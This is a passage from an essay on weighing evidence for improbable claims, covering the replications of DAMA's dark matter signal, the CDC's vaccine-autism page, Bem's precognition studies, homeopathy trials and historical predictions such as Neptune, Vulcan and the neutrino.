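Two teams avoided this judgment by using sodium iodide, the same material as DAMA. COSINE-100 ran in South Korea from 2016 to 2023, and ANAIS-112 ran in Spain from 2017 until January 2026. Whatever dark matter is, it should affect sodium iodide the same way in Spain as in Italy. A seasonal effect in DAMA's laboratory at Gran Sasso would probably look different elsewhere, or not appear at all.

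The measurement is hard because the crystals contain traces of radioactive material. ANAIS-112 recorded around 1,800 flashes a day between 1 and 6 keV, and DAMA's cycle would add or remove about six. To check their methods, Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*, simulated about 10,000 experiments with DAMA's cycle included. On average they recovered its amplitude to within about 4%. They then combined six years of real data from each detector. The amplitudes below are flashes per day per kilogram per keV:

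| Energy range | DAMA/LIBRA | COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 combined | Exclusion of DAMA's cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 keV | 0.0105 ± 0.0011 | 0.0005 ± 0.0019 | 4.68σ |
| 2–6 keV | 0.0102 ± 0.0008 | 0.0027 ± 0.0021 | 3.53σ |

Both combined amplitudes are consistent with no cycle. If the true amplitude were the same everywhere, a disagreement of 4.68σ would happen by chance about once in 350,000 tries, and one of 3.53σ about once in 2,400.

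If the errors are normally distributed, the measurement at 1–6 keV is about 36,000 times as probable if the crystals in Spain and South Korea have no yearly cycle as it is if they have DAMA's cycle. For 2–6 keV the figure is about 120, which is still a strong result. The two figures can't be multiplied together because the ranges share most of their data.

A Bayesian reanalysis of the first three years of data looks much less decisive. In *Search for Annual Modulation in Combined ANAIS 112 and COSINE 100 Data*, Godse and Desai (2025) compared a regular cycle with a constant rate and got Bayes factors for the cycle between about 0.9 and 3.9, depending on the priors. By the usual standards, a factor below about 3.2 is barely worth mentioning, and only two of their 16 were higher. They concluded that the data provide no evidence for a cycle.

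Their numbers are no evidence against a cycle either, because they asked about such a wide range of cycles. They allowed any amplitude from close to zero to more than seven times DAMA's. A cycle with almost no amplitude is nearly the same as a constant rate, so it fits flat data about equally well. In some of their comparisons, the cycle could also have almost any period between 15 days and nearly four years. DAMA's claim is much more specific, which makes it easier to refute.

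### What could still save DAMA's claim

The two replications could share a fault. The same manufacturer, Alpha Spectra, grew the crystals for both from similar powder, and the detectors have similar designs. If there were a 1% chance that something about these crystals hides a dark matter signal, the factor of 36,000 would shrink to about 100.

The most serious candidate is the amount of light that a collision produces. A nucleus hit by a particle gives off less light than an electron with the same energy. In 1996 the DAMA team measured the light from a sodium nucleus as 30% of the light from such an electron. The ANAIS team got about 21% for its own crystals. If both are right, a collision that DAMA records at 3 keV would appear at about 2 keV in ANAIS, and physicists who compare the same range of brightness in both experiments are comparing different collisions.

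The ANAIS team dealt with this by looking between 1.3 and 4 keV, where collisions from DAMA's 2–6 keV range should appear. It again found no cycle, and excluded DAMA's cycle at 4.2σ. Most recent measurements of other crystals have also given lower values than DAMA's, so DAMA's figure may be wrong. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that ANAIS can't fully check the 1–6 keV range in this way, because some of the collisions would be too faint.

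The teams also use different methods to discard false flashes from their light sensors. A mistake there could hide a yearly cycle, but only if the share of real flashes a team discards varies with the seasons in exactly the way needed to cancel the cycle. DAMA's crystals are also purer, which makes DAMA more sensitive but doesn't explain why a cycle this large would vanish in the other detectors.

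Some physicists suspect that DAMA's analysis creates the cycle. The team subtracts the average rate for each year and looks at what remains. If the background changes slowly over the years, this leaves a sawtooth pattern that looks like a yearly cycle. When the COSINE team analyzed its own data in a similar way, it found a cycle about as large as DAMA's, but peaking at the opposite time of year. Radioactive material decays, so the background normally falls. For the analysis to create DAMA's June peak, the background would have to keep rising, and nobody has a good explanation for that. Outsiders can't check because the DAMA team has not made its data public, though the other two teams have shared theirs.

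DAMA's critics are in a weaker position than Weber's in one respect, because Weber's critics found the programming error and the four-hour gap, and nobody has found a comparable mistake in DAMA's work. An explanation of DAMA's cycle would make a hidden fault in the replications less likely. But physicists can have good evidence that dark matter didn't cause the cycle without knowing what did. They can also reject DAMA's detection without doubting that dark matter exists, just as they rejected Weber's without giving up on gravitational waves.

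The remaining doubts are specific enough to test. The ANAIS team is still analyzing its full data, which it expects could raise the exclusion to about 5σ. The SABRE collaboration plans one sodium iodide detector at Gran Sasso and another in an Australian gold mine, where summer comes in December but a dark matter signal should still peak in June. Physicists are also preparing to test DAMA's original crystals independently. If those crystals give off more light than the others, DAMA's defenders will have a stronger case.

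### "Have not ruled out"

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency had said on the old page, which Good Morning America quotes, that studies had shown no link. It wrote on the new page that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, because studies "have not ruled out" a link between autism and the vaccines that infants receive.

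The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed on the CDC's page with an asterisk. The FactCheck.org article *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* explains that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had promised a senator not to remove such statements. The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, but *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the page still described the heading's claim as not evidence-based.

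Some of the largest studies come from Denmark, where researchers can use national records to follow nearly every child. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that autism was equally common whether or not children had the vaccine, or whatever amount of aluminum they received. (Manufacturers add small amounts of aluminum to some vaccines to strengthen the immune response.)

| Danish study | Children | Comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
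|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 537,303 | Autism with and without the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |
| 2019 | 657,461 | Autism with and without the same vaccine | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) |
| 2025 | About 1.2 million | Developmental conditions, including autism, per extra milligram of aluminum | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) |

In the 2019 study, about 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis. The top of the interval, 1.02, is a 2% relative increase in risk, or about one extra case for every 5,000 vaccinated children. A larger effect would be hard to reconcile with the data. But if the vaccine caused autism in one child in 50,000, the researchers would almost certainly not have noticed.

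They could study more children, but they would need four times as many to halve the width of the interval. To estimate the ratio to within 0.1%, they would need more than five billion, over twice as many children as there are in the world. Even that would not rule out an increase of 0.05%.

A larger study also doesn't remove bias. Taken literally, the 2025 result means that aluminum slightly protects children from developmental conditions. A more likely explanation is that the children who got more aluminum differed a little in other ways, for example because some parents delay vaccines for a child who already has problems. With 1.2 million children, researchers can measure a difference so small that they can't tell whether it comes from aluminum or from bias.

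Nobody can rule out every possible effect of anything. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that by the CDC's reasoning pregnant women should stop driving, because nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism. A critic in NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) made the same point about chicken nuggets. Studies would have failed to rule out a link whether or not vaccines cause autism, so the CDC's statement that they haven't ruled one out has a Bayes factor of 1, like the practical joker's picture of the tow truck.

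It is more useful to decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, and then check whether the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit is a 10% increase, the 2019 study meets this test and the 2002 study doesn't. People can disagree about the limit, but once it is set, a study could settle whether the effect is below it.

The CDC page's better argument is that nobody has shown that seven other vaccines given before a child's first birthday don't cause autism. Researchers have included most of these vaccines in autism studies, but not always separately. A null result for the measles vaccine is only indirect evidence about the hepatitis B vaccine, just as a null result in xenon is indirect evidence about sodium iodide.

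Researchers have tested the reasons people gave for suspecting vaccines in general: first a mercury-based preservative, then aluminum, then the number of substances that provoke an immune response. None of the studies supported a link. Someone who now suspects the hepatitis B vaccine in particular needs a new reason. Without one, they are like a detective who names a suspect with no evidence pointing to him.

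As evidence, the page cited an increase in one autism-related diagnosis from the supplementary tables of the 2025 Danish study. The researchers had made more than 540 secondary comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of those would look significant by chance even if aluminum had no effect.

The vaccine studies could share a fault too. Doctors can't ethically withhold the measles vaccine from a random half of children, so researchers have to compare children whose parents made different choices. But the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries, with over 5.6 million people. A hidden bias would have to cancel a real effect across different health systems and several study designs.

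Kennedy's department has also been looking for a link. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that, by August 2026, the department's research had yet to produce evidence of one. A null result from people who expect to find a link would be hard to blame on their bias. But the department is working in private, so outsiders can't judge how likely its search was to find anything.

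## What tests of precognition and homeopathy have achieved

If researchers test enough useless treatments, some will pass by luck, and people will cite those results for years. How often a positive result is wrong depends heavily on which treatments the researchers choose to test. Suppose they run 100,000 trials, each of a different treatment, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate:

| Treatments that really work | True positives | False positives | Share of positive results that are correct |
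|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| None | 0 | 5,000 | 0% |

The trials are equally good in every row. But if only one treatment in 1,000 works, a doctor who believes every positive result will be wrong more than 98% of the time.

The negative results are much more reliable. In the 1-in-1,000 case, all but 20 of the 94,925 are correct. But people learn very little from them, because anyone who knew the odds was already 99.9% sure that each treatment was useless, and a negative result raises that only to 99.98%.

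Retesting the positive results for two more rounds would leave about 51 treatments that work and 12 that don't. The working treatments would be valuable, but finding each one would take about 2,000 trials. If one treatment in ten worked, a single extra round would leave 6,400 that work and 225 that don't, and finding each working treatment would take about 18 trials.

### Bird and Autzen on failed replications

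The philosopher Alexander Bird (2021) uses this arithmetic in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy* to explain why so many findings in psychology and medicine have not held up. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen, for example, could reproduce only six of 53 cancer studies. Bird points out that even careful researchers would publish many false findings if most of their ideas were wrong, though many people blame careless or dishonest research.

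Bird thinks many of these ideas are improbable because psychologists have little established theory to derive them from. The phrase "thinking outside the box", for example, led some researchers to test whether sitting outside a large box makes people more creative. False findings also inspire more false ideas. The claim that a powerful posture makes people bolder drew on an earlier finding that smiling makes people enjoy things more, and both later failed to replicate.

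Increasing the power of the studies wouldn't help much. If one idea in ten is true, only 69% of positive results are correct even with perfect power. Bird would rather lower the false positive rate, to about 0.5% in this example. Physicists are much stricter, and announced the Higgs boson only when the probability of getting such a strong signal by luck was about one in 3 million.

Autzen objects in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* (2022) that Bird treats very different kinds of hypotheses alike. A drug that has reached a large randomized trial usually has some evidence behind it, and may have an even chance of working. With 80% power, 94% of positive results from such trials would be correct. In a low-power search through thousands of genes, the figure might be 0.4%. To explain the overall failure rate, Bird would need to know how many hypotheses of each kind researchers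 test.

Autzen also says Bird leaves out selective reporting, which raises the real false positive rate above 5%. If that rate were 20%, only 31% of positive results would be correct, even if one idea in ten were true.

Amgen's results suggest that Autzen is right to look for another cause. Suppose the original studies and the replications all had 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The improbability of the ideas tested would then be enough to explain six successes in 53 replications only if about one idea in 175 was true. That seems very low for ideas that cancer researchers thought worth testing.

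### Bem's nine experiments

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist, reported nine experiments on precognition in a leading psychology journal. About 100 people took part in Experiment 1, the one with the two curtains. When the picture was erotic, they guessed correctly 828 times out of 1,560 (53.1%), compared with the 780 expected by chance. Luck would produce a result at least this good about once in 100 tries. With other pictures, they did no better than chance.

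By itself, this is weak evidence for precognition. Even if we assume the hit rate that fits the data best, the results are only about 19 times as probable as they would be by luck. If Maria started at a billion to one against precognition, as she did with telepathy, she would still be at more than 50 million to one against it.

But eight of Bem's nine experiments gave statistically significant results. If precognition isn't real and each experiment had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least eight successes is about one in 3 billion. Even with a 30% rate, it would be about one in 2,300. So Bird's explanation can't fully account for these results, however improbable precognition is. Either Bem had found a real effect, or he had left out many failures, or his methods produced false positives far more often than the official 5%.

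Critics suspected Bem's methods. His effects tended to be larger in experiments with fewer participants, which could mean that he stopped some experiments when the results looked good. A researcher who keeps checking the results and can stop at any time will reach a significant result much more than 5% of the time, even if there is no real effect.

In *Failing the Future* (2012), Ritchie and colleagues report three failed attempts to reproduce another of Bem's effects, in which practicing words after a memory test seemed to improve people's scores on that test. The journal that had published Bem's experiments rejected the paper because, as Bird notes, it had a policy of not publishing replications.

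Few psychologists came to believe in precognition, but Bem had given them a reason to worry about their own work. Rabeyron explains in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (2020) that Bem had used the same procedures and statistics as many social psychologists. Psychologists who thought these methods had misled Bem therefore had to ask how often they misled other researchers.

### The Transparent Psi Project

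The psychologist Zoltan Kekecs wanted a test that neither side could easily dismiss. He and his colleagues recruited 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation, including Bem, and 14 who didn't. The two sides spent months agreeing on how to repeat Experiment 1. They also approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome before anyone collected data.

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, describe the precautions. The software ran on a central server, which copied the guesses to a public archive during the experiment so that nobody could delete unwelcome results unnoticed. Every experimenter had to send in a video of a practice session. Outside auditors checked the software, the data and the videos. The team would stop only at planned points, and only if four statistical tests agreed.

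Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people between January 2020 and April 2022. They made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and got 18,876 right, or 49.89%. If Bem's hit rate had been correct, they would have got about 20,080 right, give or take 100.

Kekecs and his colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, using a range of possible effects that Bem and two colleagues had proposed in an earlier dispute. On those assumptions, the results were 72 times as probable under random guessing as under precognition. Someone who began at even odds should now give this kind of precognition about a 1.4% chance.

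The project gives strong evidence that Bem's result in Experiment 1 was an error of some kind, but it doesn't show that nobody ever has precognition. It also had little chance of detecting a very small effect. If people's true hit rate were 50.2%, the four tests would have wrongly favored chance more than half the time.

The result still counts against other psi experiments. Defenders often concede that single studies are unreliable but argue, as *Beyond self, time, and space* does, that the effects become significant when researchers combine many studies. Experiments like this one had done especially well in one such analysis, which found a clear positive effect across 14 of them. Kekecs and his colleagues tested more than twice as many people as all 14 together and did not find the effect.

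Most scientists already thought precognition was nearly impossible, so the results could hardly change their minds, but they did change the minds of some believers. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, one of the skeptics on the panel, writes in *The Psi of Eros* (2023) that he was surprised to see several believers say in an online forum that they had revised their views. He admits that if the experiment had favored Bem, he would probably have gone on thinking that a flaw was more likely than precognition.

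His admission resembles Jaynes's response to Mrs. Stewart's scores, though it may sound unfair. The audits and public data made error and fraud much less likely than in Soal's experiments, but perhaps still no less likely than precognition seemed to Wagenmakers.

### How psi researchers answered

Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* reports that Patrizio Tressoldi, who ran one of the ten laboratories, argued that the project should have chosen people who had done well before and tested them in a mental state that favors psi. That would be a reasonable next experiment. But Bem had reported his effect in people not selected for psychic ability, so Tressoldi's argument doesn't explain why the effect disappeared.

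Dean Radin, another psi researcher, objected that such strict recording may interfere with the phenomenon. If he is right, people can observe psi only when it is hard to distinguish from mistakes. His objection could explain this experiment's result even if psi exists, but it also weakens the evidence from looser experiments that seemed to support psi.

Others have suggested that believers score above chance and skeptics below it, so the two groups cancel out. Kekecs and his colleagues checked for this and found no sign that some people consistently scored above or below chance. The experimenters' beliefs also made no difference to the scores.

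A follow-up shows how easily even careful research can produce a misleading result. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, ran three more versions online, with 26,483 people in all. In the first, people guessed right only 49.48% of the time. Nobody had predicted a score below chance, but it was low enough to look significant, so the team designed a larger study to try to replicate it. The score was again below chance, with 49.65% correct in 127,000 guesses. The effect disappeared in the third study, where 50.07% of 217,800 guesses were correct.

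If the researchers had stopped after two studies, they could have announced that people unconsciously avoid erotic pictures they have not yet been shown. Even if the first low score was due to luck alone, a second study would appear to confirm it about once in 40 tries. Across the three studies and the original project, 49.87% of about 420,000 guesses were correct, which is well within the range of luck. Even a true hit rate of 50.2% would be very hard to reconcile with that total, so these studies also test much of the range of hit rates that the first project could not.

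Walleczek and colleagues say that some psi researchers treat the failure to replicate as a psi effect. In one version of this explanation, the experimenter's own psychic powers spoil the results. False positives also appear once and then vanish, so researchers need a further prediction that would distinguish this explanation from luck. The first attempts to find such a prediction have failed.

### What the episode taught about ordinary research

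The statistician Andrew Gelman had declined to join the project. He expected any psi effect to be tiny and hard to measure, and he feared that a chance positive result would add to the confusion. He would have preferred to put the same effort into testing claims from ordinary psychology, such as the claim that words about old age make people walk slowly.

Kekecs pointed out that if psi doesn't exist, every positive result in the field comes from luck, bias, mistakes or fraud, so its literature shows what these can produce when there is nothing to find. Researchers can't learn this as easily from a field where some effects are real. On this view, tests of precognition can help researchers in other fields, such as those studying headaches, even if the tests never find precognition.

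The project also shows that tests of improbable claims can be strict enough for most positive results to be correct. In simulations, its rules wrongly favored precognition less than once in 5,000 tries and detected a true hit rate of 51% more than 95% of the time. Suppose researchers ran 100,000 tests with these error rates, and one in 1,000 of the claims tested was true. They would get about 95 true positives and 20 false ones, so 83% of the positive results would be correct instead of 1.6%. The simulations only account for errors due to chance, so the audits were still important.

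Planning and agreeing on the protocol for this test took about nine months, which Kekecs and colleagues say is too long for most studies. That much work makes sense for a claim that many people believe and argue about, but not for every implausible one.

### Why a 30C remedy contains none of its original substance

Homeopaths start with a substance that causes certain symptoms in healthy people and use it, greatly diluted, to treat those symptoms in the sick. They dilute it in steps and shake it hard at each one. The letter C means a step of one part in 100, so a 30C remedy has gone through 30 of them:

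(1/100)³⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰

Suppose the homeopath begins with a liter that contains one mole of the substance, which is about 6 × 10²³ molecules. For table salt, that would be 58 grams. The expected number of molecules in a liter of the finished remedy is

6 × 10²³ × 10⁻⁶⁰ = 6 × 10⁻³⁷

A patient would have to drink more than a million times the volume of the sun to expect to swallow a single molecule of the original substance. The last molecule has probably gone by about the twelfth of the 30 dilution steps, so the remaining 18 dilute only water.

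This calculation doesn't apply to every homeopathic product. A 6C remedy made the same way still has about 600 billion molecules of the original substance per liter, a trillionth of the starting concentration. Few substances have any effect at such low concentrations, though chemistry doesn't rule it out. For a 30C remedy to work, the water would have to keep some trace of a substance that is no longer there. Homeopaths often put a drop of the remedy on a sugar pill and let it dry, in which case the water would also have to pass that trace on to the pill.

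### What reviews of the trials found

Researchers have tested homeopathy in hundreds of trials. In 1997 Klaus Linde and colleagues combined 89 of them in *The Lancet* and found a large benefit over placebo. In 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional medicine, and gave most weight to the largest and best trials in each group. Robert Mathie, a researcher at the British Homeopathic Association, led a 2014 review of trials in which a homeopath chose a remedy for each patient.

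The table puts all their results on one scale. A ratio below 1 means that patients did better on the treatment than on placebo.

| Review | Trials | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linde and colleagues, 1997 | All 89 | 0.41 (0.34–0.49) |
| Linde and colleagues, 1997 | The 26 better ones | 0.60 (0.48–0.75) |
| Shang and colleagues, 2005 | 8 large, better homeopathy trials | 0.88 (0.65–1.19) |
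| Shang and colleagues, 2005 | 6 large, better conventional trials | 0.58 (0.39–0.85) |
| Mathie and colleagues, 2014 | All 22 | 0.65 (0.52–0.82) |
| Mathie and colleagues, 2014 | The 3 most reliable | 0.51 (0.30–0.86) |

In the first two reviews, the benefit of homeopathy shrinks as the trials get better, as we would expect if bias in poor trials caused much of it. Conventional treatments kept a clear benefit in the best trials. Mathie's review doesn't show this pattern, but three trials are very few, and he and his colleagues urged caution because most of the evidence was poor. In 2015, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council assessed 176 studies of 61 conditions and found no reliable evidence that homeopathy worked for any of the conditions.

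Someone who looked only at the trials could still dispute Shang's conclusion. In 2008 Rainer Lüdtke and the homeopath Lex Rutten showed that it depended on which trials counted as large. All 21 of the better homeopathy trials together gave a ratio of 0.76, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.99, which is just statistically significant by the usual test. But that result has a Bayes factor of at most about 8, even if none of the trials was biased. Evidence of that strength might persuade someone to try a new painkiller, but it is far too weak to overturn the chemistry that a 30C remedy contradicts.

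In a 2010 report, a committee of the British Parliament called homeopathy scientifically implausible but gave this no weight, because some treatments worked long before anyone knew how. Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, finds this inconsistent. Doctors once didn't know how aspirin worked, but the committee had accepted evidence that homeopathy was unlikely to have any mechanism, which is a reason to expect it to fail.

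### The case against more trials

Steven Novella, the neurologist who defended prior probability, and the surgeon David Gorski argued in 2014 that researchers should stop running trials of treatments like homeopathy. Novella explains in *Researching Magic* that these trials use money, researchers' time and willing patients that could go to more promising treatments. Small early studies are especially likely to give false positives, which lead to larger studies, so it may take 10 to 20 years to show that a treatment is useless. Meanwhile, its sellers can point to the research as a sign that scientists take it seriously. Novella writes that the US government had spent billions of dollars on alternative medicine without getting useful results.

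They also consider the trials unethical, according to Pulse's *Trials of complementary therapies 'testing magic'*. Patients who join a trial usually hope to help find something that works. If the researchers think the chance of that is practically zero, they should at least tell the patients.

Edzard Ernst, a physician who spent much of his career testing alternative medicine, proposed a compromise in March 2026. Researchers would test a highly improbable treatment on patients only after it had shown a convincing effect in the laboratory, such as a biochemical change that other scientists can reproduce. In *Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence*, published in July, Ernst (2026) argued again for considering plausibility before running a trial, and also when interpreting its results and writing guidelines for doctors.

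In the 1-in-1,000 example, suppose researchers required each treatment to pass three independent laboratory tests, each as accurate as the trials. About 64 of the 100,000 treatments would go on to trials in patients, and about 51 of those would work. The researchers would miss nearly half of the treatments that work, but they would spare many patients from useless trials.

Laboratory tests also produce false positives. In 1988 *Nature* published experiments by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste in which antibodies seemed to affect blood cells even after he had diluted them until none were left. When investigators visited his laboratory and had the staff repeat the work without knowing which tubes were which, the effect disappeared. A later review covered 67 kinds of laboratory experiment on such dilutions. Nearly three quarters of the replicated studies reported effects, but no positive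 result was stable enough for every team to reproduce, so by Ernst's standard 30C remedies should not have reached patients.

### "Plausibility bias"

In *Plausibility and evidence* (2013), Rutten and several other homeopathic doctors say "plausibility bias" keeps their critics from judging the trials fairly. Their colleague Peter Fisher gave the example of antibiotics for coughs and colds, according to Respectful Insolence's *Homeopathy and plausibility bias* (2011). Many doctors prescribe antibiotics for these infections even though viruses cause most of them and antibiotics don't kill viruses. Fisher thinks the same doctors would never accept such weak evidence for homeopathy.

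Antibiotics are held to a lower standard of evidence than homeopathy, but this is a better argument for being stricter about antibiotics than for being more lenient about homeopathy. The heart drugs tested in CAST are a much more serious example of what can happen when doctors trust a treatment because it sounds plausible.

Rutten and colleagues borrow the philosopher Susan Haack's comparison of science to a crossword, in which an answer has to fit both its own clue and the answers that cross it. They treat whether homeopathy works as the main entry and how it could work as one of the crossing entries. Gorski, replying on Science-Based Medicine, accepts the comparison and argues that the crossing answers come from chemistry, physics and biology, where most are already firmly established. He would reconsider if homeopathy reliably cured something like metastatic pancreatic cancer, but he thinks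 a few trials that barely reach significance are more likely to be wrong than all the crossing answers.

The homeopaths also say that experience raised their confidence, because many patients improved after adding homeopathy to ordinary treatment. But people usually try something new when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. If 70% get better with an inert pill and 75% would with a real remedy, each recovery favors the remedy by a Bayes factor of only 1.07. A doctor who counts recoveries without knowing how many patients would recover on an inert pill can become very confident without good reason.

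### Are more trials worth running?

The existing trials of homeopathy have been useful. NHS England advised doctors in 2017 to stop prescribing homeopathic remedies, and France stopped reimbursing patients for them in 2021. Both decisions relied on the lack of clinical evidence, which is easier to explain to a patient than a dilution of 10⁻⁶⁰. People were already buying these remedies, which was a good reason to find out whether they worked. The trials also let researchers like Shang see how much apparent benefit poor methods can create.

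Another small trial would add very little. If researchers ran 100 more trials of an inert remedy, about five should come out positive by chance, and sellers would quote those five. The other 95 would confirm what chemists already believe and would probably not persuade homeopaths, who have explained away null results before.

Wagenmakers wondered whether researchers could test homeopathy the way Kekecs tested precognition. Such a test would be a better use of money than 100 small trials, as long as homeopaths helped to choose the remedy and the illness, and agreed beforehand on what result would change their minds. If they couldn't name such a result, researchers would have little reason to ask patients to take part.

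## How theoretical judgements about unobserved entities turned out

Tests of precognition and homeopathy have so far agreed with the theories that seemed to rule them out. Scientists have had more mixed results using theory to judge whether something unobserved, such as a distant planet or a new particle, existed. In the best-known cases we usually now know who was right, so we can also ask how good their reasons were at the time.

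### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early 1840s, the planet Uranus was drifting away from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of every known planet. Some, including Britain's Astronomer Royal, George Airy, wondered whether the law became inaccurate so far from the sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and supposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus. He worked out where it should be and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory. Galle looked on the night the letter arrived, in September 1846, and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. (The English mathematician John Couch Adams had made similar calculations earlier, and *The History of Astrometry* (2012) notes that people still argue about how much credit he deserves.)

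Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly swivels, mostly because of the other planets. In 1859 he found that it was swivelling 38 arcseconds per century faster than predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to about 43. Le Verrier again supposed there was an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, this time between Mercury and the sun. He called the planet Vulcan.

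Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor with a small telescope, reported to Le Verrier that he had watched a dot cross the sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, and announced the discovery of Vulcan in January 1860. Other reports followed, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) describes how, by 1879, an astronomer could list supposed sightings of such bodies going back to 1761. But nobody managed to predict when Vulcan would cross the sun and then see it happen. Le Verrier still believed in the planet when he died in 1877.

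In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains Mercury's extra motion without another planet. In his theory, the orbit turns during each revolution by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the sun and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers already knew every number in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust, whereas Vulcan's supporters could choose whatever mass and distance gave the right answer.

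Both times, Le Verrier had to blame either Newton's law or the assumption that astronomers knew of every large body nearby. That assumption had just failed for Uranus, so suspecting it again in 1859 was reasonable. The alternatives also looked contrived. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall found that Mercury's motion would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but the moon's motion later ruled this out.

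The difference between Neptune and Vulcan should have become clearer as the searches continued. Neptune is so faint that astronomers could easily have missed it, so their failure to notice it was weak evidence that it didn't exist. Vulcan should have crossed the sun regularly and been visible during eclipses, so failing to find it was stronger evidence. In 1909 the director of California's Lick Observatory, whose staff had photographed three eclipses, declared the question closed. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit came six years later, so astronomers had good evidence against Vulcan before they had a better theory.

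The same reasoning later led to the discovery of Pluto by accident. Percival Lowell thought a ninth planet was causing the remaining irregularities in the orbits of the outer planets, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto while looking for it. After discovering Pluto's moon Charon in 1978, astronomers could calculate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to cause the irregularities Lowell described. These largely disappeared once astronomers used a better figure for Neptune's mass.

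### The neutrino

In the 1920s physicists found that energy was missing from beta decay, a kind of radioactivity. The nucleus loses a fixed amount of energy when it emits an electron, but the electrons came out with anything from almost none of that energy to all of it. *The Neutrino* recounts that Niels Bohr was prepared to believe that energy isn't conserved in these decays. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle without electric charge carried off the missing energy. *Perspectives in High-Energy Physics* quotes him calling this idea a "desperate remedy".

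Eight days later he explained his reasons to the physicist Oskar Klein, in a letter printed in *Proceedings "Neutrino Astrophysics"*. Electric charge was conserved in beta decay, and he saw no reason why energy should behave differently. If energy could vanish, something very strange would also have to happen to weight. He admitted that neither argument was compelling. Better evidence was that no electron ever carried more energy than the nucleus had lost. Such a sharp limit would have no obvious cause if energy were conserved only on average.

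By 1934 physicists had a theory of how the new particle, now called the neutrino, interacts with matter. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls used it to estimate that a neutrino could typically cross about 10¹⁶ kilometers of solid matter, or a thousand light-years, before reacting with a nucleus. They concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino" (quoted in *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A*, 2018). Bethe and Robert Bacher said much the same in 1936. According to *Neutrinos and Particle Physics Models* (2019), detecting one required sensitivity to improve by a factor of 10¹³.

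Much of that improvement came from nuclear reactors, which nobody could have planned for in 1934, before fission was discovered. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan first considered putting a detector next to an exploding atomic bomb, but eventually put it beside a 700-megawatt reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina. The reactor sent trillions of antineutrinos (the neutrino's antiparticles) through every square centimeter of the detector each second. Each antineutrino had about four chances in 10¹⁹ of reacting with a proton in a meter of water, but so many passed through that the experimenters recorded about three reactions an hour.

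They could recognize these reactions because each produces a positron and a neutron. The positron meets an electron almost immediately and gives off gamma rays. A few microseconds later, a cadmium nucleus absorbs the neutron and gives off a second burst. Few other events produce that pair of signals. In June 1956 they sent Pauli a telegram saying that they had definitely detected neutrinos, and that the reaction was about as rare as theory predicted.

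Bethe and Peierls were roughly right about how seldom neutrinos react but wrong to think nobody could observe them. They could calculate the reaction rate from physics, but they had to guess what experimenters would be able to build. When Reines reminded Bethe of the prediction, Bethe replied that you shouldn't believe everything you read in the papers. Pauli had also doubted that neutrinos could be observed, and *Neutrino* says he handed over the case of champagne he had bet.

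Most physicists had accepted the neutrino long before 1956. Fermi's theory worked well, and in 1942 James Allen had measured nuclei recoiling as they would if they had emitted an unseen particle. *The formalism of neutrino oscillations* (2018) counts his experiment as evidence for the neutrino. Like Le Verrier, Pauli had kept a well-tested law and proposed something unseen. But he was luckier than Le Verrier was with Mercury, because energy is conserved in beta decay.

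### Mach and atoms

The Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach thought science should describe, as economically as possible, what people can observe. He accepted atoms as an aid to calculation but did not believe they existed. When others brought them up, he reportedly asked, "Have you seen one?"

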